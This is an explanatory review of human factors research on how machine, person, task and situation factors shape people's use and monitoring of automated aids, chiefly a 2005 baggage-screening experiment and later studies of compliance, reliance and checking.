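# Predicting when people use or monitor automated systems: how machine, person, task and situation combine

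## The two decisions and the four kinds of influence

An automated aid is a machine or program that does part of a task, or advises on it, while a person stays responsible for the result. Examples include autopilots and programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors. Human factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, have long been interested in these aids because a person and an aid together sometimes do worse than the aid's designers expected. Some people leave a good aid switched off, while others follow a poor one without checking it. Psychologists have found it hard to predict who will do which, and under what conditions.

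In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (2005), Stephanie Drzakowski, who later published as Stephanie Merritt, described a computer simulation of airport baggage screening that she had built for her master's thesis. The screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and presses "search" or "clear". Another button switches on an automatic weapons detector, which takes five seconds per image and then displays either a flashing red light with the word "ALERT!" or the word "SAFE" in blue. The message is only advice, and the screener still has to press "search" or "clear".

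The screener first decides whether to use the detector for this bag. Using an aid means switching it on, consulting it or handing it control when one could manage without it. Once the detector is on, the screener decides whether to monitor it. Monitoring means checking an aid's output, or the evidence behind it, for errors while the aid is in use. A screener who monitors studies the image to see whether the detector's message fits it, instead of just pressing the button the message indicates.

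One attitude can push the two decisions in opposite directions. Trust is a person's expectation that a particular aid will do its job, and a screener with high trust in the detector has good reason to switch it on and little reason to check its verdict. A single "reliance" score that combined use and monitoring would blur both effects. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gives another reason to keep them separate. When an aid is always present, its accuracy and the difficulty of the task both affect how much people depend on it. When people can switch the aid on and off, a small body of research suggests that their choice depends on a combination of trust and self-confidence, and not on accuracy or difficulty. Depending on an always-present aid is not quite the same as monitoring it less, since people's dependence on an aid can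 change without a change in how often they check it. Still, the factors that explain one decision may not explain the other.

### Sorting the influences

Drzakowski ended her thesis with four types of influence on these decisions: machine, person, task and situation. The table sorts some examples from a screening checkpoint by type.

| Kind of influence | What it is a property of | Examples at the checkpoint |
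|---|---|---|
| Machine factor | The aid | How often the detector is right; whether its errors are missed weapons or false alarms; whether it displays the stage its scan has reached |
| Person factor | The person, who brings it to the work | Conscientiousness; skill at reading X-ray images; experience; self-efficacy, the belief that one can do the task well without the aid |
| Task factor | The work itself | How cluttered the bags are; how long the session lasts; the cost of a missed weapon compared with a needless search |
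| Situation factor | The circumstances in which the work is done | Noise and interruptions; a queue of passengers; a supervisor looking on |

Person factors matter at real checkpoints. In *Airline Passenger Security Screening* (1996), the National Research Council described the differences in aptitude among screening staff as seemingly large, and listed the match between an employee's aptitudes and the job as one of the factors that affect performance.

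Other examples are harder to place, and researchers have classified them differently. Drzakowski put dividing one's attention among several tasks under situation, next to distraction. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, named the number of tasks right after task difficulty, in a list that also includes fatigue, rewards and penalties and doesn't separate the work from its circumstances. Pearson and colleagues (2016), in a paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, called workload a "situational factor", though much of a person's workload comes from the work itself. The word "context" doesn't settle the classification either, because Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the Domain of Technology Impact User Trust*, took it to cover, in models of trust, variations in both the system and the task.

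Time pressure is also hard to assign to a single kind of influence. Long lines at an airport annoy passengers, so screeners hurry. Drzakowski imitated this pressure by deducting ten points for every minute that passed. The line is part of the situation and the deduction is part of the scoring rules, but both give the screener a reason to work faster.

Most of these cases can be settled by asking whether an outside condition could change without altering the assignment, meaning what the person has to do, with what materials and under what instructions and scoring. If it could, it is a situation factor, and if not, it is a task factor. A deadline in the instructions is therefore a task factor, while a queue is a situation factor. Doing several jobs at once is a task factor when the assignment includes all of them, as a pilot's does, and a situation factor when the extra work comes from outside,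 for example because a colleague has gone home sick. By this rule, Drzakowski's deduction is a task factor that stands in for a situation factor. This limits what one can conclude from it, because people may not respond to a points rule as they would to a queue of forty passengers.

The influences of machine and task can also be hard to separate. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 85 percent of bags that hold a weapon and 85 percent of bags that don't. If 300 bags in every 1,000 hold a weapon, the detector raises 255 correct alarms and 105 false ones, so about three alarms in ten are false. If only 10 bags in 1,000 hold one, about nineteen alarms in twenty are false. The detector is the same in both cases, but weapons are rarer in the second, which is a property of the task. A screener who stops believing the alarms is therefore responding to both the machine and the task.

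Trust does not fit neatly into any row of the table. Drzakowski counted it as a person factor, but she distinguished attitudes such as trust, which depend heavily on how the aid behaves, from dispositions such as conscientiousness, which a person has before encountering the aid. It is clearer to say that trust in a particular aid forms when a person encounters it and then affects both decisions. A general disposition to trust machines is fully a person factor.

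### Main effects and interactions

Sorting the factors does not show how they combine. A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factors. An interaction is when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Psychologists call that second factor a moderator.

The figures below are invented. They give the share of an aid's recommendations that people check, for people low and high in conscientiousness, on two tasks.

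| | Long, quiet task | Short, busy task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less conscientious people | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| More conscientious people | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Difference (percentage points) | +20 | −20 | 0 |

Conscientious people might keep checking the aid through a long, quiet session after others have stopped paying attention, but on the busy task they might focus on their other jobs and leave the aid unchecked. Averaged over the two tasks, the trait makes no difference, so its main effect is zero. The interaction is large, because the trait's effect is 40 points higher on the long task than on the busy one. The task is the moderator here.

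The same figures fit in one equation. Let C be +1 for more conscientious people and −1 for less conscientious people, and let L be +1 for the long task and −1 for the busy one. Then

percentage checked = 45 + (0 × C) + (5 × L) + (10 × C × L).

The zero in front of C means that the trait has no main effect. The 5 means that people check somewhat more on the long task, and the 10 is the interaction between trait and task. For a conscientious person on the busy task, the sum is 45 + 0 − 5 − 10, or the 30 percent in the table. A researcher who leaves out the last term will predict 40 percent for everybody on the busy task and 50 percent on the long one, and conclude that personality does not matter.

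The average effect of zero also depends on the mix of tasks. If three-quarters of the observations came from the long task, the average effect of the trait would be +10 points. If they all came from the busy task, it would be −20 points. Three researchers could therefore report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, and all be right about the tasks they used.

A trait that has no influence anywhere also has an average effect of zero, so a zero average does not necessarily mean there is a hidden interaction. Effects cancel out exactly only in the special case where they are equal and opposite. If the trait had made no difference on the busy task, instead of a difference of −20, its average effect would have been +10, and a large enough study could have found it without considering moderators.

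Interactions can involve more than two factors. The pattern in the table might hold only for an aid whose errors are easy to spot, which would make it a three-way interaction of person, task and machine. If the pattern also disappeared whenever a supervisor was watching, it would be a four-way interaction.

### Misuse, disuse and the trouble with prediction

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they traced it mostly to alarms that go off falsely. (They had a further term, abuse, for what designers and managers do when they automate work without due regard for the people who must then live with it.)

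Classifying behaviour as misuse or disuse requires a standard, which Dzindolet and colleagues took from the theory of rational choice. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would do better. For example, a screener might always follow a detector's message when she would be right on 70 percent of bags alone. Assuming that misses and false alarms are equally serious, following the detector is better than ignoring it if it is right on 85 percent of bags, but is misuse if it is right on only 65 percent. Predicting that she will be wrong to follow the message, and not just that she will follow it, therefore requires knowing how accurate both she and the detector are.

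Dzindolet and colleagues described experiments in which people relied too much on an automated aid in some cases and too little on much the same aid in others. Participants viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, and a program gave its own verdict. When people saw the verdict before answering, they erred on 27 percent of the slides where the program was wrong and 13 percent of those where it was right, which points to misuse more than disuse. In other studies, people saw the verdict only after answering, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the program's would count towards a small reward. Of those who had learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the contrast to the timing of the verdict, but called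 the evidence indirect. It is indirect, because the studies also differed in what they measured: errors on single slides in the first, and one choice at the end in the others.

Parasuraman and Riley wrote that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence the use of automation, but that "interactions between factors and large individual differences" make use difficult to predict. Riley (1995), in *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, had earlier warned flight deck designers that interactions between the operator, the system and the environment may lead to errors in ways that are not obvious during design.

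Large individual differences help predict whether people will use or monitor an automated system only once somebody has found a measurable trait that goes with the differences and works in the same direction from one job to the next. Until then, they make prediction harder because they add scatter that nothing measured can explain.

### The claim of 2005

In Drzakowski's experiment, self-efficacy, conscientiousness, extraversion and the desire to reduce mental effort predicted neither use nor monitoring. She offered an explanation in her conclusion, in two sentences that are easy to mistake for a single claim.

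In one she wrote that it may be difficult to identify the effects of individual differences "independent of a consideration of situational and task characteristics". In this weak form of the claim, person effects exist, or some do, but a researcher who ignores the task and the situation may have trouble detecting them. The invented table shows how that could happen.

She wrote in the other sentence that accurate prediction of both decisions "may depend on the interactions of all four types of influences". This is the strong form of the claim, and it could be false even if the weak form is true. For example, conscientiousness might raise monitoring on long tasks, as she suspected, but so little that a forecast based on the machine alone would be nearly as accurate.

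Both sentences use the word "may" and are suggestions for later research. Her experiment varied the machine and the person but used only one kind of task in one laboratory setting, so it could not have tested either suggestion. It would count against the weak form if a trait predicted monitoring about equally well across many tasks and settings, because researchers could then find the trait's effect without considering task or situation. It would count against the strong form if a forecast that only added up the separate effects did as well on new people in new settings as one that also included interactions.

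The strong form also has two readings, and Drzakowski's wording allows either. Four factors can interact in six pairs, in four groups of three, or all together. On the strict reading, accurate prediction requires the four-way interaction, meaning that the way person, task and machine combine changes with the situation. On the looser reading, each of the four kinds has to take part in some interaction that matters, and a few pairwise interactions could be enough. Her own proposals for further work fit the looser reading better, because they were mostly about pairs, such as whether the effect of conscientiousness grows as a task wears on.

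## A test of individual differences: the 2005 baggage-screening experiment

Drzakowski recruited 253 undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest, who took part for course credit. She assumed they had almost no experience of reading X-ray images. They had 20 minutes to screen as many bags as they could from a set of 120 images, which she had assembled with help from the Transportation Security Administration, the agency responsible for screening at American airports. About three bags in ten held a gun or a knife. The top scorer in each experimental condition won $50. Students gained and lost points as follows:

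| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Finding a weapon | +100 |
| Missing a weapon | −100 |
| Clearing a harmless bag | +25 |
| Searching a harmless bag | −25 |
| Each minute that passes | −10 |

Under these rules, and before the deduction for time, a screener who never made a mistake would average 47.5 points a bag, and one who searched every bag would average 12.5. A screener who always followed the detector would average about 33 points if it was right for 85 percent of bags with weapons and 85 percent of bags without. If it was right for only 65 percent of each, the average would be about 14, hardly more than from searching every bag, and each scan took five seconds.

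### The three manipulations

The students first filled in questionnaires on conscientiousness, extraversion and complacency potential, which is a person's general readiness to trust automation. They then practised for one minute without the detector. Drzakowski tried to raise or lower their self-efficacy by telling some that they had been right on 90 percent of the practice bags and others that they had been right on 45 percent, regardless of how they had actually done.

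She then told students in the high-trust condition that the detector was right 85 percent of the time, never broke down and always gave the same verdict on the same bag. Their detector also displayed the stage its scan had reached. She told those in the low-trust condition that it was right 65 percent of the time, sometimes failed and could give different verdicts on the same bag. Their detector displayed only the word "scanning" and produced an error message on about a quarter of bags. Because accuracy, reliability, consistency and display all changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

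The third manipulation was meant to change affect, or how much people liked the detector. It was called "your automated assistant" in half of the conditions and "the Automatic Weapon Detector" in the other half. Earlier research had found that people liked a computer more when it was labelled a teammate.

The manipulations had mixed success. Self-efficacy averaged 3.50 on a five-point scale after the flattering score and 3.20 after the discouraging one, a moderate difference. Liking averaged 3.04 with the friendlier name and 2.87 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

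In the digitised text of the thesis, Drzakowski's check on trust shows the opposite of the intended result. Average trust before the task is listed as 2.73 in the high-trust condition and 3.08 in the low-trust condition. But the same table shows a positive correlation between condition and trust, and she treated the manipulation as a success. The two labels were most likely swapped. If they weren't, the manipulation backfired, and students trusted the better detector less before they had used it.

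### Low use and a second version

Pilot tests had suggested that people would use the detector often enough for Drzakowski to study their choices, but in the main experiment they rarely used it. Eighteen students never switched it on. She reports that the whole sample used it on an average of 57 percent of bags, which includes 124 students whose use was fixed at 100 percent, so the other 129 must have averaged about 16 percent.

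With so little use, there was almost no monitoring to study, so Drzakowski added a second version in which the detector came on by itself for every bag. She tested predictions about use on the 129 students who had a choice, and predictions about monitoring on the 124 who did not.

This solved the shortage of data but separated the two decisions. At a checkpoint with an optional detector, only people who have chosen to switch it on face the second decision. In the second version, people who would have left it off faced that decision too, and they may well check the detector's verdicts differently. The experiment also cannot show whether a trait that makes people use the detector more also makes them monitor it less.

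Low use of the detector was not necessarily disuse. Among the students with a choice, those who used it more scored fewer points (r = −.23), and the disadvantage was greater with the poorer detector. This doesn't prove that using it lowered their scores, because students who found the images hard to read may have both asked for more help and made more mistakes. But it could have, because the scans took time and the poorer detector's advice was worth little. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues also found reluctance to use advice in a later X-ray screening study, *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. They gave people simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and found high disuse of both.

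### Trust and liking

Students who trusted the detector more used it more. For trust measured before the task, the standardised regression coefficient (beta) was .32. Among students of equal self-efficacy, one standard deviation more trust went with about a third of a standard deviation more use. For trust measured after the task, beta was .39. If trust and use were unrelated, a coefficient as large as either of these would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

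Drzakowski measured monitoring by counting how often people disagreed with the detector, both in total and when it was wrong. This measure is indirect, because someone can check the detector's result and agree with it. People with higher trust after the task had correctly disagreed less often (beta = −.36). The relation with trust before the task was in the same direction but weaker (−.15), and a relation at least that strong would appear about one time in nine by chance if there were no real relation.

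Someone forecasting monitoring can use only the earlier measure, which was not clearly related to the outcome in this experiment. The later measure may partly reflect what happened during the task, since people who catch a detector making many errors have reason to trust it less.

Drzakowski's regressions also combined students who had the better detector with those who had the poorer one, without adjusting for the difference. Part of the relation between trust and behaviour could therefore come from differences between the detectors rather than between the students.

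Liking had the strongest relation with use (r = .61). Drzakowski measured it only after the task, so people may have come to like the detector because they had used it. She argued against this because use would then have raised liking more when the detector was good, and she found no such interaction. Her argument is weak, because use could raise liking by about the same amount for both detectors. Her own data also provide some evidence that use raised liking, since students who had the detector on for every bag liked it more than those who had a choice, and she attributed the difference to their greater use of it.

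People who liked the detector less disagreed with it more often when it was wrong (r = −.38). One passage of the thesis reverses this relationship, suggesting that people who dislike an aid may avoid monitoring it, but the thesis's conclusion gives the correct direction.

Because the friendlier name did not change liking, the experiment could not show that liking causes use. Merritt's later work on users' moods and emotions includes *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (Merritt, 2011). *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* reports another later experiment with an X-ray screening aid, which successfully induced certain emotions, but these were not significantly related to trust in the aid or reliance on it.

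### The measures that predicted neither decision

The next table gives the correlations for the remaining person measures, each with a 95 percent interval. The interval, calculated for this report from the correlation and the number of students, shows roughly the range of true correlations compatible with the data.

| Person measure | Use of the detector | Correct disagreement with it |
|---|---|---|
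| Conscientiousness | .03 (−.14 to .20) | .03 (−.15 to .21) |
| Extraversion | .02 (−.15 to .19) | .04 (−.14 to .21) |
| Wish to reduce mental effort | .11 (−.06 to .28) | .04 (−.14 to .21) |
| Self-efficacy | −.07 (−.24 to .10) | −.02 (−.20 to .16) |
| Complacency potential | .12 (−.05 to .29) | −.06 (−.23 to .12) |

Every interval includes zero, but each also includes correlations of .10 or more in at least one direction. Complacency potential did correlate with trust before the task (r = .23), but no longer did by the end. Drzakowski took this to suggest that people adjust a general attitude to machines once they have used a particular one. She also noted that the questionnaire was unreliable, which would tend to weaken any correlation with behaviour.

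Drzakowski expected self-efficacy to matter mainly in combination with trust. She predicted that people with high trust and low self-efficacy would use the detector most and question it least. The interaction between trust and self-efficacy did not significantly predict use or correct disagreement. It came close to the conventional significance threshold for total disagreement (p = .06 with trust measured before the task), but the students who disagreed least were high in both trust and self-efficacy, contrary to her prediction.

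She then compared the 30 heaviest users with the 30 lightest and found that the product of trust and self-efficacy was higher among the heavy users. She suggested that the interaction might therefore predict extreme levels of use. But the heavy users had more trust, which by itself raises the product. Testing the interaction means checking whether the product improves the prediction once trust and self-efficacy are in the equation, and in her regression it did not.

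Unexpectedly, more conscientious students scored slightly fewer points across both versions (r = −.15). They may have worked more slowly and screened fewer bags, though Drzakowski did not test this. The correlation was one of nine exploratory correlations with points, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Harder bags and visible weapons

The X-ray images varied in difficulty. Easy ones showed two to four items, with any weapon in plain view. The hardest showed five to nine items, with any weapon angled or partly hidden. Drzakowski compared the difficulty levels in an appendix, after some participants said they consulted the detector when they couldn't see the answer at once. These comparisons are the experiment's only evidence about task factors.

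Students used the detector more on medium images than on easy ones, and most on the hardest. This doesn't fit well with the research Patton summarised, which found that the choice to switch an aid on does not depend on difficulty. Students were most likely to overrule the detector's wrong verdicts on easy images and least likely to do so on the hardest. They may have checked the hard images just as carefully and failed to see the mistake.

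Drzakowski also separated the detector's two kinds of error. On easy images, students were much better at overruling a wrong "SAFE" than a wrong "ALERT!". She had expected this, because a missed weapon seems far worse than a needless search. She had also expected the gap to widen as the images got harder, but it disappeared on medium and hard images. The gap on easy images may have more to do with visibility than with the consequences of each error, since a gun in plain view proves that "SAFE" is wrong.

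Results in the same appendix suggest that person and task may interact. As the images got harder, use became more strongly related to liking and to post-task trust. Men were increasingly less likely than women to use the detector as difficulty rose. Trust before the task was related to correct disagreement only on the hardest images. We would expect patterns like these if her claim about moderators is correct.

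These changes are weak evidence for it, however. Drzakowski looked for them after seeing the data, and she did not test whether they were larger than chance would produce. She also did not report whether conscientiousness or extraversion mattered more on harder images than on easier ones, the most relevant comparison for her explanation of why those traits had failed to predict anything.

### Her explanations for the null results

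Drzakowski gave a different explanation for almost every null result, where she could not distinguish an effect from zero. Twenty minutes might have been too short for conscientious people to stand out, because everyone starts a task fairly motivated. The $50 prize and public concern about airline safety might have made even careless students careful. For extraversion, she noted that the vigilance studies behind her prediction had often lasted hours, and that looking for weapons might be too interesting to bore an extravert. She suggested using tasks of at least 30 to 60 minutes, or comparing early and late stages of the same task.

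Her data give some support to her explanation for the wish to reduce mental effort. Students reported about the same mental load whether the detector was optional or always on. The image stayed on the screen during the scan, so they had little to do except look for the weapon themselves. If the detector saved no effort, people who wanted to save effort had no particular reason to use it. She expected such effects to appear when people have several tasks or many distractions. Her explanation for complacency potential was similar, because earlier researchers had expected it to matter only when one operator looks after several functions.

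The explanation based on motivation is less convincing. The top scorer in each of eight conditions won $50, so the average student had about one chance in 32 of winning. Elsewhere in the thesis, Drzakowski lists the students' motivation as a limitation, because real screeners might care more about doing well. If strong motivation hides the effect of conscientiousness, the trait should matter even less at a real checkpoint than it did in her laboratory.

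She could not explain why self-efficacy was almost unrelated to use. The false scores had changed students' self-efficacy, so the manipulation had worked. The correlation with use was close to zero in both halves of the task (−.09 and −.05), so an early effect had not faded as students learned how good they really were. She therefore concluded that something about the task, the situation or the sample might determine whether self-efficacy matters.

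### From null results to moderators

Drzakowski's explanations are reasonable hypotheses, but the null results do little to support them. Take the correlation between conscientiousness and total disagreement, which was .08 among 124 students. To find its 95 percent interval, one converts the correlation to Fisher's z, a scale on which its sampling error is nearly constant:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 0.080

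The standard error is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√121 ≈ 0.091. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.098 and 0.258, which convert back to correlations of about −.10 and .25.

That interval is consistent with at least three accounts of how conscientiousness affects monitoring. The trait might have no effect in any task. It might have no effect in a short, absorbing task but a large one in a long, dull task, as Drzakowski suspected. Or it might have the same small effect in every task, with a correlation of, say, .16.

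The first two accounts both predict a correlation of zero in this experiment, so the result cannot favour one over the other. The third predicts .16. The observed value of .08 is halfway between these predictions, so it fits a small constant effect as well as it fits an effect that is absent here but present elsewhere. A study of this size would also fail to detect a true correlation of .10 about four times in five, so the sample size could have hidden the effect without any moderator.

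The case for a moderator is stronger for self-efficacy, because an earlier experiment had a positive result. In 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurising plant and found that they handed more control to the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves. The difference from baggage screening might be due to the plant or its operators, but the two experiments also tested different predictors. Lee and Moray used the gap between trust and self-confidence, while Drzakowski tested self-efficacy alongside trust and in interaction with it. Her estimate for self-efficacy and use was also in the expected direction, with an interval reaching −.24, so the two experiments may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

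The experiment gives even less support to the strong form of her claim, that all four kinds of influence interact. Trust before the task had a correlation of .30 with use, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in use between students. Interactions could explain much of the rest, but so could traits she did not measure, errors in the questionnaires and choices that vary from bag to bag for no lasting reason.

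A direct test would measure the same trait in a short task and a long one and compare the two correlations. Finding a significant correlation in only one of the tasks would not be enough to show that task length mattered. Suppose that a two-hour version with another 124 students gave a correlation of .25 between conscientiousness and disagreement. That correlation would be statistically significant, while the original .08 was not. If the true correlation were the same in both versions, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

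## Measuring use and monitoring

Drzakowski measured use and monitoring by counting how often people switched an aid on and how often they disagreed with it. Other measures are possible, and the choice matters for prediction because a trait that seems unrelated to one count may be related to another.

### Counting use

The most direct measure of the decision to use an aid is the share of cases in which people switch it on, provided they are free to leave it off. But this measure counts all cases equally, so a baggage screener who uses a detector on the hardest fifth of bags scores 20 percent, the same as one who uses it on a random fifth.

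For aids that run continuously, such as autopilots, researchers can record the percentage of time under automatic control. Someone who hands over control once, halfway through a session, scores 50 percent, as does someone who switches every minute. Researchers can distinguish the two by also counting the switches.

Many aids give advice on every case without being asked, so there is nothing to switch on. Researchers then often count how often people's answers match the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems, call this the agreement fraction. Its main weakness is that people can agree with an aid they ignore. Suppose a screener is right on 90 percent of bags and pays no attention to the detector, which is right on 85 percent and makes its errors independently of hers. They will still agree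 on 78 percent of bags:

(0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.78.

If the detector is right on only 65 percent of bags, she and the detector will agree on 62 percent. Researchers comparing the two figures might conclude that she relied more on the better detector, although she used neither.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking people for an answer both before and after they see the advice, then counting how often they change it. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this method. But committing to an answer first may make people less willing to take advice, and Dzindolet and colleagues explained the disuse in some of their experiments this way.

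### Counting checks

The most direct way to measure monitoring is to require people to take an action that a computer can log before they can see the evidence. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, had 125 students act as drone operators. On one display, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair. Another display held four images, one of which might show a threat, and an automated aid announced whether there was one. Students could see only one display at a time, so Schuler counted every switch to the images as a check and could distinguish students who followed the aid without checking from those who looked first.

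A log of this kind records that someone opened the images, but not how carefully they examined them. It may also understate how much people would check in a workplace where the evidence is always in view, because each switch between displays took half a second and students could not see the circle while looking at the images.

Eye trackers can measure monitoring when the evidence stays on the screen. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone with an aid that monitored the aircraft's systems. Frequent false alarms made them look more at the raw readings and less at their other tasks. Like the log, eye movements don't show whether a person who looked at a gauge compared it with what the aid had reported.

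Researchers can also plant failures and count how many each person catches. This shows whether checking works, which matters most for safety, but it mixes effort with skill. Someone who checks carefully but misreads the evidence gets the same score as someone who never looked. The number of failures is also hard to choose. Three per person allows only scores of 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent, which is too coarse for studying differences between people, but with many more, people learn to check during the experiment.

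In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students do a tracking task while watching a gauge that was hard to read. One group had an aid that failed to report a problem on 32 of 80 trials, and those students caught 95 percent of the problems it missed. However, the researchers had told them what kind of error to expect, and few people at work would keep an aid that failed so often.

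Disagreement with wrong advice is the easiest measure to collect because it requires only people's answers and the correct ones, but it misses checks that end in agreement. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, another group of students had an aid that gave many false alarms. They responded to 93 percent of its correct alarms, almost the same as the 96 percent in a group whose aid was perfect, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds in the perfect-aid group. The researchers inferred that the slower group was checking the gauge before agreeing.

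Counting disagreements with an automated system as monitoring can also include cases where people didn't check anything. In Schuler's experiment, students in the group with the least accurate alarms were rejecting 36 percent of alarms without looking at the images by the last quarter of the session. A count of disagreements would have included each false alarm rejected this way as a successful check.

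Few studies directly count how often people check alarms. Schuler also combined 22 earlier studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. Twelve of them reported how often people followed alarms blindly, but only three reported how often people checked the alarms.

When an aid is optional, only the people who switch it on can monitor it. Suppose 40 of 100 people choose to use an aid and check 30 percent of its verdicts. The other 60 distrust it and would check 70 percent if they had to use it. The observed rate is 30 percent, but making the aid compulsory would raise it to 54 percent even if nobody changed their habits. A trait that affects who uses the aid can therefore seem to affect monitoring too. Reporting the share of people who used the aid alongside their checking rate at least makes this problem visible.

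### Alarms and silences

Many aids either raise an alarm or stay silent, and people can respond differently to each. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when the aid gives an alert, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as it gives none. (Reliance in this narrow sense is only part of what most writers mean by relying on an aid.)

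An aid is right when it gives an alarm for a real problem (a hit) or stays silent when nothing is wrong (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it stays silent during a real problem (a miss) or gives an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). The next table gives the counts of these outcomes for the two imperfect aids that Dixon and colleagues tested, followed by what the students did. The students' percentages combine the rates that the researchers published separately for correct and incorrect advice.

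| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 8 | 40 |
| Aid right overall | 48 of 80 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Alarms that were right | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Silences that were right | 8 of 8 (100%) | 40 of 72 (56%) |
| Compliance: students acted on an alarm | 67% | 100% |
| Reliance: students did not act during silence | 92% | 48% |
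| Overall agreement with the aid | 70% | 53% |

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, and negative predictive value is the share of silences that are right. One aid was prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Both were right on 60 percent of trials, but their positive and negative predictive values were reversed. Students acted on every alarm from the aid prone to misses but distrusted its silences. Looking only at overall agreement, which combines responses to alarms and silences, would suggest that students simply depended more on the aid prone to false alarms.

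In this experiment, misses affected only reliance, while false alarms seem to have affected both reliance and compliance. If people responded only to how often each kind of message was right, misses would lower only reliance and false alarms would lower only compliance. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a problem, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But they did worse at the tracking task during these silences than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Each group had only about eight students, and Schuler calls the later evidence mixed on whether the two kinds of error have separate effects.

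Combining compliance and reliance can also hide the effect of a trait. A cautious screener might search every bag that sets off the detector and many that don't. Her caution would raise her compliance and lower her reliance, so her overall agreement with the detector might be no different from anyone else's. In a meta-analysis of eight records, which the National Science Foundation's repository lists beside *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, the researchers recommend reporting compliance and reliance separately. They also recommend reporting the aid's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections instead of its overall accuracy.

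### Trust ratings and behaviour

A trust questionnaire is much easier to administer than any of these measures, but it cannot replace them, partly because a single rating cannot track two behaviours that move in opposite directions. In the group with the least accurate alarms in Schuler's experiment, 18 percent of alarms and 96 percent of silences were correct. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the share of alarms that students followed blindly fell from 26 to 6 percent, while the share of silences they accepted blindly rose from 47 to 66 percent. Their average trust was 48 out of 100 in both quarters.

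Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, compared trust with behaviour while an aid's accuracy changed. Online participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. The researchers analysed data from 80 people, after excluding those whose first answers were little better than guesses.

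The study measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. Dependence rose by about two percentage points per step in the group whose aid improved and fell by about three per step in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Trust did not differ detectably between the groups or change detectably over time.

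Dependence therefore followed the aid's accuracy only loosely, changing by 10 to 15 points when accuracy changed by 50. Part of that change may not be a response to the aid, because people may have been less confident on the trials where they disagreed with a better aid. When the aid is perfect, people disagree with it only when their own first answer was wrong, and they may well have felt unsure of those answers. When the aid is right half the time, someone who is right on 70 percent of trials will have been right in seven out of ten disagreements. Even so, a researcher with only the trust ratings would have seen no change in either group.

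Final accuracy is not a good measure of dependence either, although Holland and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with a similar design used it as one. A person might be right on 70 percent of trials alone and switch her answer in 40 percent of her disagreements with the aid, however good it is. She will finish with 82 percent of her answers right if the aid is perfect and 62 percent if it is guessing, even though she depends on it equally in both cases.

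Raees and Papangelis give a more general reason for not relying on trust ratings. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. They may also have to rely on a system they do not trust. Trust should still be treated as a possible cause of the behaviour, but a study that also uses it as the outcome cannot find out how much it affects that behaviour.

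### How much checking is right

Judging whether a person checks too little requires knowing how often they should check. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people are complacent only if they check less often than the best possible strategy requires. Missed failures do not prove complacency, they said, because even an ideal operator with several tasks would sometimes be looking elsewhere when the aid failed.

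Finding that strategy requires the failure rate, the loss from missing a failure and the loss from each look. Suppose an automatic controller fails on average once every ten hours, and the operator loses 80 points for each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. She also loses one point per look, because looking takes her away from her other work. If she looks every T hours, she loses 1/T points an hour by looking. A failure will start, on average, halfway between two looks, so it will last T/2 hours before she sees it. With 0.1 failures an hour, the expected loss from unnoticed failures is 0.1 × 80 × T/2, or 4T points an hour.

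| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected loss from failures, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The total is lowest when she looks every 30 minutes. In general, the best interval is

T = √[2 × cost of a look / (failures per hour × cost per hour unnoticed)].

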